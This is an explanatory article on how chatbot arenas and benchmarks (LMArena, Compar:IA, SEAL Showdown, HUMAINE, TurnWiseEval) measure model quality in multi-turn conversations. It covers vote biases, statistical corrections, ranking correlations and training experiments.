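This is still the basic procedure. Arena's current FAQ says the models change after every vote, even within the same chat, and its *How It Works* page says users can keep chatting in the same conversation after the models' names appear.

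LMArena numbers the votes within a session in sequence and calls each vote's number its *evaluation order*. This number can differ from the number of turns. Someone who sends three messages to the first pair of models before voting casts a vote of order one on a three-turn conversation. If they send one more message to the next pair and vote again, that vote has order two, although the conversation is in its fourth turn.

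From the second vote on, the models work mainly from a history they are given, and the user's votes decide which replies it contains. This tends to filter out mistakes. Suppose the user prefers model A's nut-free dinners to model B's. Models C and D then both receive A's menu and the request for a shopping list, and C includes ground almonds. If the user notices, D wins and its list goes into the history for the next pair. C's mistake reaches the next pair only if the user misses it or prefers C's list anyway.

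A "both bad" vote has the opposite effect, because the new models start from replies that the user rejected. Their histories also differ, as they do after a tie. If the user asks for a change to "the second dinner", one model may have to change a curry and the other a risotto. A strong model can lose the next vote because it started with the worse menu.

### How many votes follow earlier turns

In July 2025, LMArena released 140,000 conversations with votes, collected between 17 April and 25 July. About 70% of the votes were the first in their session (evaluation order one), and the highest evaluation order was 118. Among first votes on the new interface, 17.76% came from multi-turn conversations, in which the user sent more than one message before voting.

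If the 70% and the 17.76% describe the same votes, they divide the total like this:

| Type of vote | Calculation | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| First vote, after one turn | 70% × 82.24% | 58% |
| First vote, after several turns | 70% × 17.76% | 12% |
| Second or later vote in the session | 100% − 70% | 30% |

About 58% of votes followed a single exchange with no history. The figure for the new interface may be lower, because the release also contains votes from the old interface, where a session presumably ended with its first vote. If the 70% share of first votes includes those, the share on the new interface was below 70%.

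The other 42% of votes were on replies that followed at least one earlier turn, a higher share than the 2024 average of 1.3 turns would suggest. In donated ChatGPT histories, the share is twice as high, at about 83% of replies. It is certain for only 12% of votes that the competing models wrote all the earlier replies themselves, as a model does in a normal chat.

These figures are weak evidence about conversations of ten or twenty turns, because a second vote may come as early as turn two and the 118-vote session is an extreme case. LMArena assumes that all votes in a session come from one user who stays on one topic, so it counts each session once in its statistics on topics and languages. But people can change the subject without opening a new chat, so a session may not be one conversation in the ordinary sense. For the leaderboard, LMArena counts every vote, so the person who voted 118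 times had 118 times as much influence on the scores as someone who voted once.

### How later votes moved the scores

LMArena calculated the models' scores first with order-one votes only and then with all votes, and the differences were noticeable. All the Gemini models scored lower when later votes were included, as did OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored higher.

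The change in later votes must have been larger than these shifts, because first votes make up most of both calculations. For example, if 70% of votes are first votes, and a model wins 60% of those and 50% of later ones, its combined win rate is 57%, so the ten-point drop in later votes lowers the combined rate by only three points.

LMArena then looked at win rates by evaluation order. Gemini models, o3 and o4-mini won less and lost more after the first vote, while the version of GPT-4o used in ChatGPT hardly changed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet won more often, which LMArena interprets as a sign of strength in longer conversations.

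That may be right, but later votes could also differ from first votes because they come only from people who kept going, and these people may want different things. If they are more often programmers, for instance, a model that is good at programming will gain in later votes even if its replies are no better in turn five than in turn one. The released data include session numbers, so researchers could make a fairer comparison by taking only sessions with several votes and comparing the first vote in each with the later ones. This would still not account for differences between what people ask at the start of a session and what they ask later.

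The other problem is the supplied history. To test its effect, LMArena repeated the Gemini analysis using only votes in which the previous winning reply had also come from a Gemini model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fall from the first vote to the second became much smaller, and for Gemini 2.5 Flash it became smaller still. LMArena concludes that Gemini models do better when most of the history comes from other Gemini models.

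If so, part of Gemini's fall came from how the site builds its conversations and would not occur for people who chat only with Gemini. For example, a model might mix styles awkwardly when it continues from a reply by another company's model.

However, this test also selects the voters. A Gemini reply wins only when the user votes for it, so everyone in the restricted sample had just preferred Gemini. If they like how Gemini writes, they may well choose it again whatever history the models received. The test therefore can't separate the history's effect on the model from the voters' taste. Separating them would require giving Gemini the same conversation with histories from different models and assigning the results to voters at random.

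In the same test on OpenAI's models, win rates with history from the same family sometimes rose and sometimes fell with evaluation order. So neither familiar history nor loyal voters can explain the changes in general, though either could still explain Gemini's.

The safest conclusion is that scores from first votes predict scores from later votes better for some models than for others. The predictions are too high for some models and too low for others. It is still unclear how much of this comes from the models' ability to hold a conversation.

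### The multi-turn ranking

Arena also publishes a separate ranking from multi-turn votes. In October 2025, LMArena's *Leaderboard Overview* gave each model's overall rank together with its rank in several categories, including this one. Some models held nearly the same place in both, but others did not:

| Model | Overall rank | Multi-turn rank |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (thinking) | 1 | 1 |
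| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | 2 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 2 | 8 |
| o3 | 2 | 10 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 10 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 11 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 18 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 41 | 21 |

Overall, GPT-5 (high), which reasons at length before it replies, was well ahead of GPT-5 Chat, the conversational version, but GPT-5 Chat was ahead in multi-turn battles. Someone choosing between them for long chats would have picked a different model depending on whether they looked at the overall or the multi-turn column.

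The Spearman correlation between the two columns is 0.73 for the first 30 models in the table and only 0.42 for the first ten, with tied models given their average position. Both are far below the 0.98 that Graf and colleagues found for ten models in their supplied-history test, but those models ranged from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5 Chat and were much easier to rank. In LMArena's first ten, four models share rank one and five share rank two, so the overall ranking has little order for the multi-turn ranking to match.

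The ranking method also complicates the comparison. There are fewer multi-turn votes, so the confidence intervals are wider and fewer models lie clearly above any given one. This alone tends to improve ranks, and it may explain part of GPT-5 Chat's rise from tenth to third. It can't explain o3's fall, because nine models were reliably better than o3 among multi-turn votes, compared with one overall, despite the smaller sample. On the other hand, the overall ranking includes the multi-turn votes, which makes the two columns look more alike than rankings from separate votes would.

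The top places in a more recent multi-turn table, from 2026, are uncertain. The leading model, from Google, has an Arena score of 1564 ± 25, based on 605 votes. The second, also from Google, has 1545 ± 12. If the two scores are independent, the margin on their difference is √(25² + 12²), or about 28 points, which is more than the 19 points between them. The third-place model could rank anywhere from first to eleventh, and the eighth-place model anywhere from third to thirtieth.

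The companies at the top of the multi-turn table are much the same as in the overall ranking. Two Google models come first, followed by one from Meta and four from Anthropic. In the overall table that Arena (2026) published on 22 November, which draws on 9.2 million votes, three Google models come first, followed by one from Meta and six from Anthropic. Google's lead in the multi-turn table suggests that whatever hurt Gemini models in later votes in 2025 has not prevented their successors from ranking first.

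Comparing the overall and multi-turn rankings by company is a weak test, since each company has several models that could swap places without changing the result. Arena has released the full history of its leaderboards by category, so the correlation between the two rankings can be calculated across individual models and tracked over time. It would be more useful to remove the multi-turn votes from the overall ranking first, but that requires the individual votes.

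### Bold text in a French arena

Compar:IA, an arena the French government opened to the public in October 2024, also shows users two anonymous replies and lets them continue for several turns before they vote. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,113 French-language Compar:IA battles between 116 models, leaving out ties and keeping one vote per conversation. In 88.7% of these battles the user had sent only one message before voting, so an even smaller share went past the first turn than among first votes on LMArena.

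To measure how strongly presentation is associated with winning, the researchers used style control, as Arena-Hard does, with terms for bold text, headings, lists, code blocks and emoji. The calculation includes a separate strength for each chat model, so bold text doesn't get credit merely because strong models use a lot of it. The researchers counted only text visible to the user at the time of the vote, which matters because 11.2% of the conversations continued afterwards.

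They then let each of these associations differ between single-turn and multi-turn battles. A second version of the calculation also included length, vocabulary and sentence structure. The table shows how much higher a reply's odds of winning were when it had one standard deviation more of a given feature than its rival.

| Feature | Formatting only: single-turn | Formatting only: multi-turn | Fuller model: single-turn | Fuller model: multi-turn |
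|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +30.1% | +7.4% | +15.8% | +3.1% |
| Headings | +11.1% | +6.8% | +8.6% | +3.5% |
| Lists | +9.0% | +7.8% | – | – |
| Code blocks | +5.0% | +0.8% | – | – |
| Emoji | +2.4% | +6.0% | – | – |
| Length | – | – | +10.9% | +7.7% |
| Variety of vocabulary | – | – | +16.2% | +13.7% |

A 30.1% increase in the odds takes two otherwise equal models from 50:50 to about 57:43. The 7.4% increase in multi-turn battles takes them only to about 52:48, so additional bold text was associated with hardly any advantage there. Headings and code blocks also mattered less in multi-turn battles, while emoji mattered slightly more. The changes for lists, length and vocabulary were too small to distinguish from chance.

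Zilinskas and colleagues warn that this finding is not causal. Users decide whether to continue, and their decision may depend on the task, their goals or the quality of the first replies. Those who vote after one turn may simply care more about layout. Differences in subject are a less likely explanation, since the result hardly changed when the researchers allowed the effect of formatting to vary by topic.

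The way formatting was measured could also explain part of the fall in its association with votes. In a multi-turn battle, the measure counts everything each model has written so far. If one model uses ten more bold phrases per reply than the other, the difference is ten after one turn and forty after four. A voter who likes bold text equally in both cases would seem to care much less about each phrase in the longer conversation. But length adds up in the same way and its association fell far less, so this is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

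The researchers suggest that bold text and headings help most when the voter has little else to go on. A clear layout may make a single reply look well organised, but after four replies the voter has also seen whether the model followed instructions and accepted corrections. This explanation fits the numbers, but the data don't show how carefully anyone read.

If the difference is real, it affects rankings as well as individual votes. When Zilinskas and colleagues adjusted for formatting, Mistral Large fell from third to twenty-fourth and GPT-5.3 rose from forty-fifth to twenty-seventh. Nearly nine in ten votes come after a single turn, so the unadjusted ranking mostly reflects single-turn votes, where bold text is associated with the largest advantage. Models that rank high because of heavy formatting might rank lower among people who talk to them for longer. The usual style control would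 not fully fix this, because it applies one correction to all votes, and a correction fitted mainly to single-turn votes would be too strong for multi-turn ones.

Zilinskas and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle whether formatting affects votes less as people see more of a model. An arena would keep the content of the replies the same, add or remove formatting at random, and compare how many votes change after one turn and after several. If the effect does shrink, formatting should change more votes in the single-turn battles.

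## Votes collected during or after longer conversations

Most arena votes still come after a single exchange, but three newer designs collect votes later in the conversation. SEAL Showdown, from the data company Scale AI, interrupts users mid-chat and asks them to compare their current model with a challenger. Arena's Battles in Direct brings two anonymous models into a chat that the user started with a model they chose. HUMAINE, from Prolific, a company that recruits participants for online studies, requires at least three turns with both models and asks its questions at the end.

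| Design | Conversation before the vote | Who wrote the earlier replies | What the voter judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL Showdown | However much of the chat has taken place | Mostly the user's current model, which is one of the two competitors | The next reply |
| Battles in Direct | However much of the chat has taken place | The model the user chose, which need not be in the battle | The next reply |
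| HUMAINE | At least three turns, median six | Each competitor wrote its own | The whole conversation, on five questions |

The first two collect a rating for one turn in a chat, whereas *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) had people choose between two replies after every message.

### SEAL Showdown and the current model's advantage

People use Scale AI's chat application much like any other chatbot, picking a model and switching whenever they like. They aren't paid, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025), but they get free access to models that would otherwise cost hundreds of dollars a month. From time to time, the application proposes a comparison. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes the procedure:

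1. The user can decline, but only before seeing any reply.
2. The current model and a challenger both answer the user's latest message, side by side and without names.
3. The user picks the left or right reply, or marks both as good or both as bad.
4. The application reveals the names and keeps the winning reply in the conversation. After a tie, it keeps the current model's reply. It suggests switching to the winner, but the user decides.

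Both models receive the same earlier turns, but the current model wrote most of the replies in them, so the challenger has to continue from replies it didn't write. The user has also chosen the current model, presumably because they like it, and may recognise its style even without the name. These factors could give the current model an advantage unrelated to its general quality.

To correct for this, Scale AI adds a term to the Bradley-Terry fit, which it calls an in-flow indicator. In its simplest form, the calculation is

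P(left wins) = logistic( (β_L − β_R) + c + h · f )

where β_L and β_R are the strengths of the left and right models, and c allows for a general preference for one side of the screen. The indicator f is 1 if the current model is on the left and −1 if it is on the right, so h measures how much being the current model helps.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that all models are equally good and h is 0.2, so the current model wins 55% of the time. A popular model that is the current one in 80% of its battles would win 53% of them (0.8 × 55% + 0.2 × 45%), while a rarely chosen model that is the current one in 20% would win 47%. Without the extra term, the fit would attribute this gap to quality. The term lets the fit attribute the gap to h instead, by comparing each model's results as current model with its results as challenger. This problem affected Showdown because its users chose GPT-4.1 far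 more often than any other model.

The correction uses one value of h for every model, although some models may have more loyal users or be worse at continuing another model's work. It also removes any part of the advantage that comes from a model handling its own earlier replies well, even though this benefits people in normal use.

In Arena's ordinary battles, the history before a later vote usually contains replies that won a vote, whereas most of the history in Showdown was never compared with an alternative. If the current model mistakenly put ground almonds on a shopping list two turns ago, they are probably still there, and a challenger that notices them can win by saying so. But the challenger wrote none of the earlier replies, so the comparison doesn't test how it handles its own earlier mistakes. Users can also leave a model that disappoints them, so the models' worst conversations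 may end before Showdown proposes a comparison.

The technical report doesn't give the number of turns before each comparison, and the formula has no term for it. Showdown's results therefore don't show whether a model's advantage at turn two lasts until turn twelve. Unlike in Arena, a few very active voters have little chance to dominate the results, because users with fewer than 20 battles account for 95.3% of all Showdown battles.

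Presentation still affects votes in the middle of a chat. The left reply won 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (words or parts of words) shorter than the right one, and 67% when it was 2,000 tokens longer. Users also tended to prefer replies that took longer to load, perhaps because they took the wait as a sign of careful thought. Scale AI corrects for length, formatting and loading time in its main ranking.

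### Did the interruption cause GPT-5's low rank?

GPT-5 Chat led the first Showdown ranking in September 2025. The reasoning version ranked near the bottom when Scale AI added it two months later. Scale AI's November 2025 blog post, *SEAL Showdown*, investigates why, using three settings for how much the model reasons before it replies. Among 22 models, GPT-5 came 14th at low reasoning effort, 19th at medium and joint last at high.

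Part of this decline comes from the style correction. Slow replies tended to win more votes, so correcting for loading time lowers the scores of models that reason for longer. Without style correction, the low and medium settings tied for 18th and the high setting came 20th. GPT-5 was still far behind GPT-5 Chat, which ranked third.

Task type didn't explain the result either. OpenAI had optimised GPT-5 for coding and agentic work, but at medium effort it ranked 16th of 18 models on coding prompts and 14th on the rest.

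Scale AI then tested whether comparing models in the middle of a chat was to blame. It asked annotators to write prompts specifically to bring out differences between GPT-5 and 12 other models, and to choose the better reply. GPT-5 lost most of its battles against 11 of the 12, leaving out ties. Its win rates ranged from 25% against Gemini 2.5 Flash to 53% against o4-mini, and averaged about 35%. (The post gives a total of 846 battles, but the counts in its table add up to 918.)

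This makes it unlikely that the interruptions caused GPT-5's low rank. It is weaker evidence about conversation history in general, because the annotators differed from Showdown's users in purpose and in what they asked, and the test covered only GPT-5. Two of these differences could also have had opposite effects and cancelled out. A cleaner test would give people the same final message with and without the conversation before it, as Graf and colleagues did with an LLM judge.

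As on Showdown, GPT-5 Chat was ahead of GPT-5 (high) in LMArena's multi-turn ranking of October 2025, though not in its overall ranking. The two sites' results still differ widely on how GPT-5 (high) compares with other companies' models. Conversation history probably explains little of that difference, since GPT-5 also did badly on prompts written as tests.

### Battles in Direct

Until early 2026, Arena collected no votes from direct mode, its name for chats with a single model. It then began inserting occasional battles into these chats. Arena (2026) told users that they return to their direct chat after a battle.

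According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), since March 2026 the site has turned 10% of direct-chat sessions into battles between two randomly drawn models. Votes from these battles have counted towards the leaderboards since 12 May, and Arena planned to add the votes from March to May over the following month. The battles include earlier conversation, and their prompts tend to be longer and harder than usual, with more coding and more instructions to follow.

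Drawing both models at random removes Showdown's main asymmetry. Usually neither model wrote the earlier replies, so both must continue from a history they were given. As a result, the design measures almost nothing about how a model copes with its own history. It also records only clear choices, because Arena discards a battle if the user skips the vote. If both models forget the allergy and the user skips in annoyance, the failure doesn't affect the ranking.

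Arena found that these votes were biased towards the model on the left and towards models from the same company as the earlier replies. For example, after someone has chatted with one Claude model, another Claude model has an advantage over a Gemini model in the battle that follows.

Arena corrects both biases the way it corrects for style, using the method Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang describe in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*. Each battle is a row of data in which the left model has the value 1, the right model −1 and every other model 0. A regression on these rows predicts whether the left model wins, and anything else that might influence the vote can be added as a column with its own coefficient.

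The two new columns have the names *is_direct_battle* and *same_org_indicator*. Arena doesn't give their exact coding, but the simplest version that would do the job is

P(left wins) = logistic( (β_L − β_R) + γ · d + δ · s )

Here d is 1 in a direct battle and 0 in an ordinary one. The value of s is 1 if only the left model comes from the company whose model wrote the earlier replies, −1 if only the right one does, and 0 if both or neither do.

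A column marking direct battles can correct for a preference for the left side because the formula always predicts whether the *left* model wins. Adding the same amount γ in every direct battle therefore raises the left model's chance of winning, whichever model that is. The table shows the effect for two equally strong models, using invented values of 0.16 for γ and 0.2 for δ.

| Model from the same company as the earlier replies | γ · d + δ · s | Left model's chance of winning |
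|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.16 | 54% |
| Left | 0.36 | 59% |
| Right | −0.04 | 49% |

The fitting program estimates γ and δ from results like these. When neither model shares a company with the history, equally strong models should split their battles evenly, but the left model wins 54%, so γ is ln(54/46), or 0.16. The rise to 59% when the left model does share a company gives δ. In practice, the program estimates both coefficients and the strengths of all the models at the same time.

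The company bias is more serious than the left-side bias. If the site assigns sides at random, every model benefits from the left side about equally often, so that effect mostly cancels out. But companies whose models are popular in direct chat supply the history more often, so their models benefit more from the company bias. Suppose a model wins 55% of its battles against equally strong rivals when the history comes from its own company, and 50% otherwise. If the first kind makes up 40% of its battles, it wins 52% overall, which a plain Bradley-Terry fit would turn into an undeserved lead of about 14 points. With the extra term, the fit attributes the additional wins to δ, and the lead disappears.

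A single δ for all companies is probably too simple, though, because LMArena found such an effect for Gemini models in 2025 but mixed results for OpenAI's. If companies still differ, an average correction is too small for some and too large for others. Fitting one coefficient per company would show how much they differ but would require more votes.

This advantage may also not all be bias. As with Gemini's results in 2025, some of it may reflect voters' taste, but some may arise because a model continues more smoothly from replies that resemble its own. The corrected score estimates how good a model is without its company's advantage. In an ordinary chat, though, every model continues from its own replies, so the uncorrected advantage could be useful to someone who plans to use one model throughout.

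Arena combines these votes with those from ordinary battles, so a change in a model's overall score doesn't show how well it handles longer conversations. A gain may just reflect the larger share of coding prompts, as with later votes in ordinary battles.

### HUMAINE and the vote at the end

*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) presents HUMAINE, a study in which 23,404 participants in the United States and Britain compared 28 models. Prolific recruited them from groups defined by age, ethnicity and political affiliation and paid them £9 an hour. Each participant chose a topic and used a single text box to send every message to two anonymous models. Participants could answer the questions comparing the models only after three turns, and the median conversation had six. A small language model checked for lazy or disjointed messages and warned the people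 who wrote them. Fewer than 1.6% of participants received three warnings and had to leave.

Of the three designs, only HUMAINE has both models write all of their own earlier replies, so participants see how a mistake in turn two affects later replies. Participants also judge the finished conversation, so they can consider an early error that isn't visible in the last reply.

Participants answered five questions, choosing model A, model B or a tie for each. Four covered task performance and reasoning; communication style; fluidity and adaptiveness; and trust, ethics and safety. The fifth was about which model was better overall. Of these qualities, a single-turn test is least able to measure fluidity, which includes how well a model manages the flow of the conversation and responds to the user.

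Some models ranked very differently on task performance and fluidity, as judged by the people who talked with them. Grok 3 came second on task performance but eighth on fluidity, while Mistral's Magistral Medium came seventh on task performance and second on fluidity. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on both, and first overall.

These differences in rank may look larger than they are. Below the top two models, the overall scores were close and their uncertainty ranges overlapped, so a small change in score could move a model several places. People may also find it hard to judge the qualities separately. In a pilot study, 514 participants' ratings of task effectiveness and reasoning were so closely related that the researchers couldn't treat them as separate qualities.

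Participants declared a tie in only 10% of overall judgements, but in 65% of those on trust, ethics and safety. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely reveal the difference. The second explanation seems likely for many of these chats, since 71.5% of them were requests for information, in which a user may never mention something like an allergy that the model could later forget.

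To turn these answers into scores, the researchers extend the Bradley-Terry model to include ties:

P(A wins) = e^η / Z, P(tie) = ν / Z, P(B wins) = e^(−η) / Z, with Z = e^η + e^(−η) + ν

η is A's advantage over B, and ν sets how common ties are on a given question. A win earns one point and a tie half a point. If two equally good models tied in 10% of cases, ν would be about 0.22, and if they tied in 65%, it would be about 3.7. A model with an advantage of 0.5 would earn 0.71 points per comparison with the lower ν, but only 0.59 with the higher. Frequent ties on trust therefore push the models' scores closer together and leave fewer decisive answers to separate them.

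Participants often picked an overall winner even when they rated task performance a tie. Among those aged 18 to 34, 32% of the judgements on task performance were ties, but only 9.7% of the overall ones were, so this happened in at least 22% of comparisons. For people aged 55 and over, the minimum is about 26%. Style may have decided many of these votes, since participants of all ages called it a tie only 17 to 20% of the time. Giving people several turns before they vote therefore doesn't guarantee that they vote on how well the model did the task.

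Age influenced the rankings too. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. Magistral Medium was first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but tenth among Britons aged 55 and over. Showdown's users have a median age of 31, so it could rank models differently from HUMAINE even if conversation length made no difference. Showdown also has a style correction, which HUMAINE's formula lacks. In Showdown's November 2025 ranking, Gemini 2.5 Pro tied for first place without the correction and came 12th with it.

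### The cost of sending both models the same message

HUMAINE's participants sent the same messages to both models and could not reply to each one separately. Petrova and colleagues argue that separate conversations would soon become impossible to compare fairly. If model A gives a short factual answer and model B a long tutorial, the user will naturally ask different follow-up questions. One model might then get an easier question than the other, and the vote would partly reflect that difference in difficulty.

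There is good reason to send both models the same message in a conversation of a few turns, but the message may not suit both equally well. Suppose someone asks for a dinner plan. Model A asks whether anyone has allergies, while model B suggests three meals. If the user writes "my daughter can't eat nuts", A gets an answer to its question and B has a new constraint to work into its menu. If the user writes "swap the second meal for something quicker", A is at a disadvantage for having asked a sensible question, because it has no second meal to swap.

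Corrections cause a similar problem. If only A suggests the almond crumble and the user writes "I said no nuts", B also receives the complaint, about something it didn't do. It might apologise anyway, or remove a harmless ingredient. A user who notices this could send only messages that suit both models, but those messages test less of what makes conversation difficult.

The mismatch may also favour whichever model starts better. People will probably respond to the reply they find more interesting, so their next message will fit that model's conversation better than its rival's. A small early lead could then grow with each turn, largely regardless of how well either model handles a long conversation. Arena's ordinary battles have the same weakness if the user continues the conversation before voting, but users can avoid it by voting after the first reply, which HUMAINE doesn't allow.

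Some of the divergence between conversations is caused by the models, though those who argue for identical messages treat all of it as error. If a clear first answer makes three follow-up questions unnecessary, or a vague one leads to ten minutes of corrections, that is part of the experience of using the model. Fixed messages hide much of this difference. Letting different people talk to each model separately would capture it, but researchers would need many more conversations to average out the differences between people and topics.

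Petrova and colleagues had GPT-4.1 classify all the transcripts by task and topic. They could use the same method to mark follow-ups that refer to only one model's reply, then check whether the rankings change without those conversations. This would show how much the mismatch matters, although the remaining conversations would probably be simpler.

The paper acknowledges that its conversations are too short to show how performance declines in extended dialogue. HUMAINE also can't measure a decline within its six turns, because participants vote only once, at the end. Prolific could ask a random half of participants for a provisional vote after the first reply. Comparing their provisional and final votes would show how often further conversation changes their minds, and comparing the two halves' final votes would show whether voting early influenced the final choice.

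## Tests of whether single-turn rankings hold in multi-turn conversation

Arena votes can't isolate the effect of conversation length, because the users who keep chatting and their topics also change from turn to turn. A controlled test would give every model the same request twice, once as an opening message and once after earlier turns. The TurnWiseEval benchmark (Graf et al., 2026) comes closest to this. Most other comparisons change the questions, the judge or the kind of task along with the number of turns, which makes their results harder to interpret.

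### How TurnWiseEval works

Before designing the test, Graf and colleagues read more than 200 conversations from their institute's public chat site. They noticed two common patterns: some users keep revising one piece of work, and others explore a topic through a series of related questions. TurnWiseEval imitates the second pattern, in five steps:

1. Take an instruction from AlpacaEval and make it the last user message of a conversation.
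2. Have a language model write related questions to go before it, for up to eight user messages in all. Each must make sense on its own.
3. Have GPT-4 Turbo answer the earlier questions. Every tested model receives these same answers as supplied history.
4. Have the tested model answer the last message, and separately answer the same message with no history.
5. Have GPT-4.1 compare pairs of replies, using AlpacaEval's standard instructions for judges.

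In one example, the user asks about famous game-winning plays, and the supplied answer mentions Michael Jordan's last shot in the 1998 NBA Finals. In the last message, the user asks the model to describe a championship-winning play in the voice of a sports commentator. A model can borrow from the earlier answer or ignore it.

The researchers used GPT-4.1 to look for incoherent conversations. It flagged 64 user messages, of which they rewrote 22 and removed 39. They also kept every conversation under about 4,700 tokens to avoid measuring how models handle very long texts.

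Each model gets two scores. *Absolute* is the share of comparisons in which the model's multi-turn reply beats GPT-4 Turbo's single-turn reply to the same request, with AlpacaEval's length correction. Graf and colleagues also ran ordinary AlpacaEval with GPT-4.1 as the judge, so the two settings have the same opponent and judge and differ only in the tested model's conversation history. *Self* is the share of comparisons in which the model's multi-turn reply beats its own single-turn reply. A Self score of 50% means the earlier turns made no difference on average, and a higher score means they helped.

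| Model | AlpacaEval (%) | Absolute (%) | Difference (points) | Self (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Chat | 88.5 | 83.5 | −5.0 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 83.5 | 82.1 | −1.3 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 83.4 | 82.5 | −0.9 | 42.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 69.6 | 67.7 | −1.9 | 48.5 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 68.0 | 68.2 | +0.2 | 41.1 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 60.1 | 52.4 | −7.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 49.7 | 48.9 | −0.8 | 53.2 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 42.2 | 36.8 | −5.4 | 38.9 |
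| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.7 | 26.3 | −1.4 | 36.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.3 | 18.7 | +2.4 | 40.2 |

### Why the order holds although the losses are hard to predict

The paper doesn't give rank correlations, so those here are calculated from its table. AlpacaEval and Absolute have a Spearman correlation of 0.98 (1 − 24/990) and a Kendall correlation of 0.91, since 43 of the 45 pairs of models keep their order. AlpacaEval and Self have a Spearman correlation of only 0.39. Absolute and Self correlate at just 0.34, even though both score the same multi-turn replies.

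With only ten models, the correlation of 0.39 has a 95% confidence interval of about −0.3 to 0.8, so better models may well lose less from added turns in general. But the single-turn score is a poor guide for any particular model. Qwen 3 8B ranks seventh on AlpacaEval but first on Self, and Olmo 3.1 32B ranks sixth on AlpacaEval but last on Self.

The order can survive these uneven losses because the models were so far apart to begin with. Let s be a model's single-turn score and c the change that earlier turns make to it, so that its multi-turn score is s + c. If c had nothing to do with s, the expected correlation between the two scores would be

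r = σ_s / √(σ_s² + σ_c²)

where σ_s and σ_c are the standard deviations of s and c across models. In the table, σ_s is about 25 points and σ_c about 3, which makes r 0.99. In other words, even if earlier turns had changed the scores at random by amounts of this size, the two rankings would still agree almost perfectly. Now suppose someone compares only strong models, whose single-turn scores also have a standard deviation of 3 points. With the same random changes, r falls to 0.71.

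The two pairs that swapped places, GPT-5.2 with GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3 32B with GPT-5 Nano, were the only pairs less than two points apart on AlpacaEval. Two swaps could easily be chance, but we would expect this pattern if single-turn scores can distinguish good models from weak ones but not models of similar quality. Most people who consult a leaderboard are choosing between models near the top, where scores are close.

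Absolute and Self also give different results for how much some models lose. Llama 3.1 8B does slightly better against GPT-4 Turbo in the multi-turn setting, yet its multi-turn replies lose to its own single-turn replies about 60% of the time. Length may explain part of this difference, because only Absolute corrects for it. If a model writes shorter replies later in a conversation, a judge that favors long replies would lower its Self score more than its Absolute score. A low Self score could therefore partly reflect brevity, which many users would welcome in a fifth reply.

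Self scores also vary by chance. If the test has as many items as AlpacaEval, a model with no real gap between the two settings would usually score within about 3.5 points of 50%. GPT-5.2 and the two Qwen models are in that range. The other seven clearly did worse with the judge when replying after earlier turns.

### Training that changes one score and not the other

The correlations are across models that differ in size, data and developer. Graf and colleagues also ran a training experiment in which every version started from the same model, Olmo 3 7B, so they knew exactly what had changed.

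Their method for making training conversations, TurnWiseData, starts from real single-turn requests in WildChat. For each request, GPT-4.1 writes several other messages that the same user might have sent. Some are paraphrases, as if the user were unhappy with the first answer, and others are related questions. The method puts these messages before the original request, and a strong model writes the replies. GPT-4.1 writes each message from the original request alone, so there is no need to simulate a user who reacts to each reply. For comparison, the researchers also made "self-talk" conversations, in which a language model plays both the user and the assistant.

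They tried the data in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example replies, and in preference tuning, where it learns from pairs of replies, one marked as better. The table shows the main results, including a control in which they cut every added conversation down to its first turn.

| Training | AlpacaEval | Absolute | Self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, original data | 23.9 | 10.0 | 30.1 |
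| + 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations | 25.1 | 24.1 | 42.9 |
| + 10,000 mixed with self-talk | 25.6 | 20.7 | 41.9 |
| + the same mixture, first turns only | 25.5 | 16.9 | 40.2 |
| Preference tuning, original data | 42.8 | 37.4 | 35.0 |
| + 10,000 mixed with self-talk | 44.9 | 38.7 | 40.9 |
| + the same mixture, first turns only | 50.1 | 38.6 | 38.9 |
| + 20,000 mixed with self-talk | 44.7 | 43.4 | 44.2 |

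In supervised fine-tuning, 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations raised the Absolute score from 10.0 to 24.1, while the single-turn AlpacaEval score rose only from 23.9 to 25.1. A developer who looked only at AlpacaEval would have concluded that the new data had very little effect.

In the control, which used first turns only, Absolute still rose from 10.0 to 16.9, about two thirds of the gain from the full mixture. For Self, first turns alone account for 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained. Much of the improvement in multi-turn replies therefore came from adding good single exchanges and did not require multi-turn training data.

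But the control also strengthens the case that the two scores measure different abilities. In preference tuning, first turns alone raised AlpacaEval by 7.3 points and Absolute by only 1.2. In supervised fine-tuning of the same small model, the TurnWiseData conversations raised Absolute by 14.1 points and AlpacaEval by 1.2. The preference tuning therefore mostly improved opening replies, while the fine-tuning mostly improved later ones. The two scores can still correlate highly across models, because companies that train a model well usually improve both abilities at once.

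Some of the gain may come from familiarity with the format. TurnWiseData and TurnWiseEval both put related questions first and the original request last, so the tuned model had been trained on conversations very similar to the test. The untuned model also had a gap of 13.9 points between the two settings, nearly twice the largest in the ten-model table, and models with smaller gaps have less to gain. Supervised fine-tuning with the 10,000 TurnWiseData conversations also lowered the model's scores on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 81.3 to 76.7, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, from 66.7 to 61.4. Preference tuning changed both scores very little.

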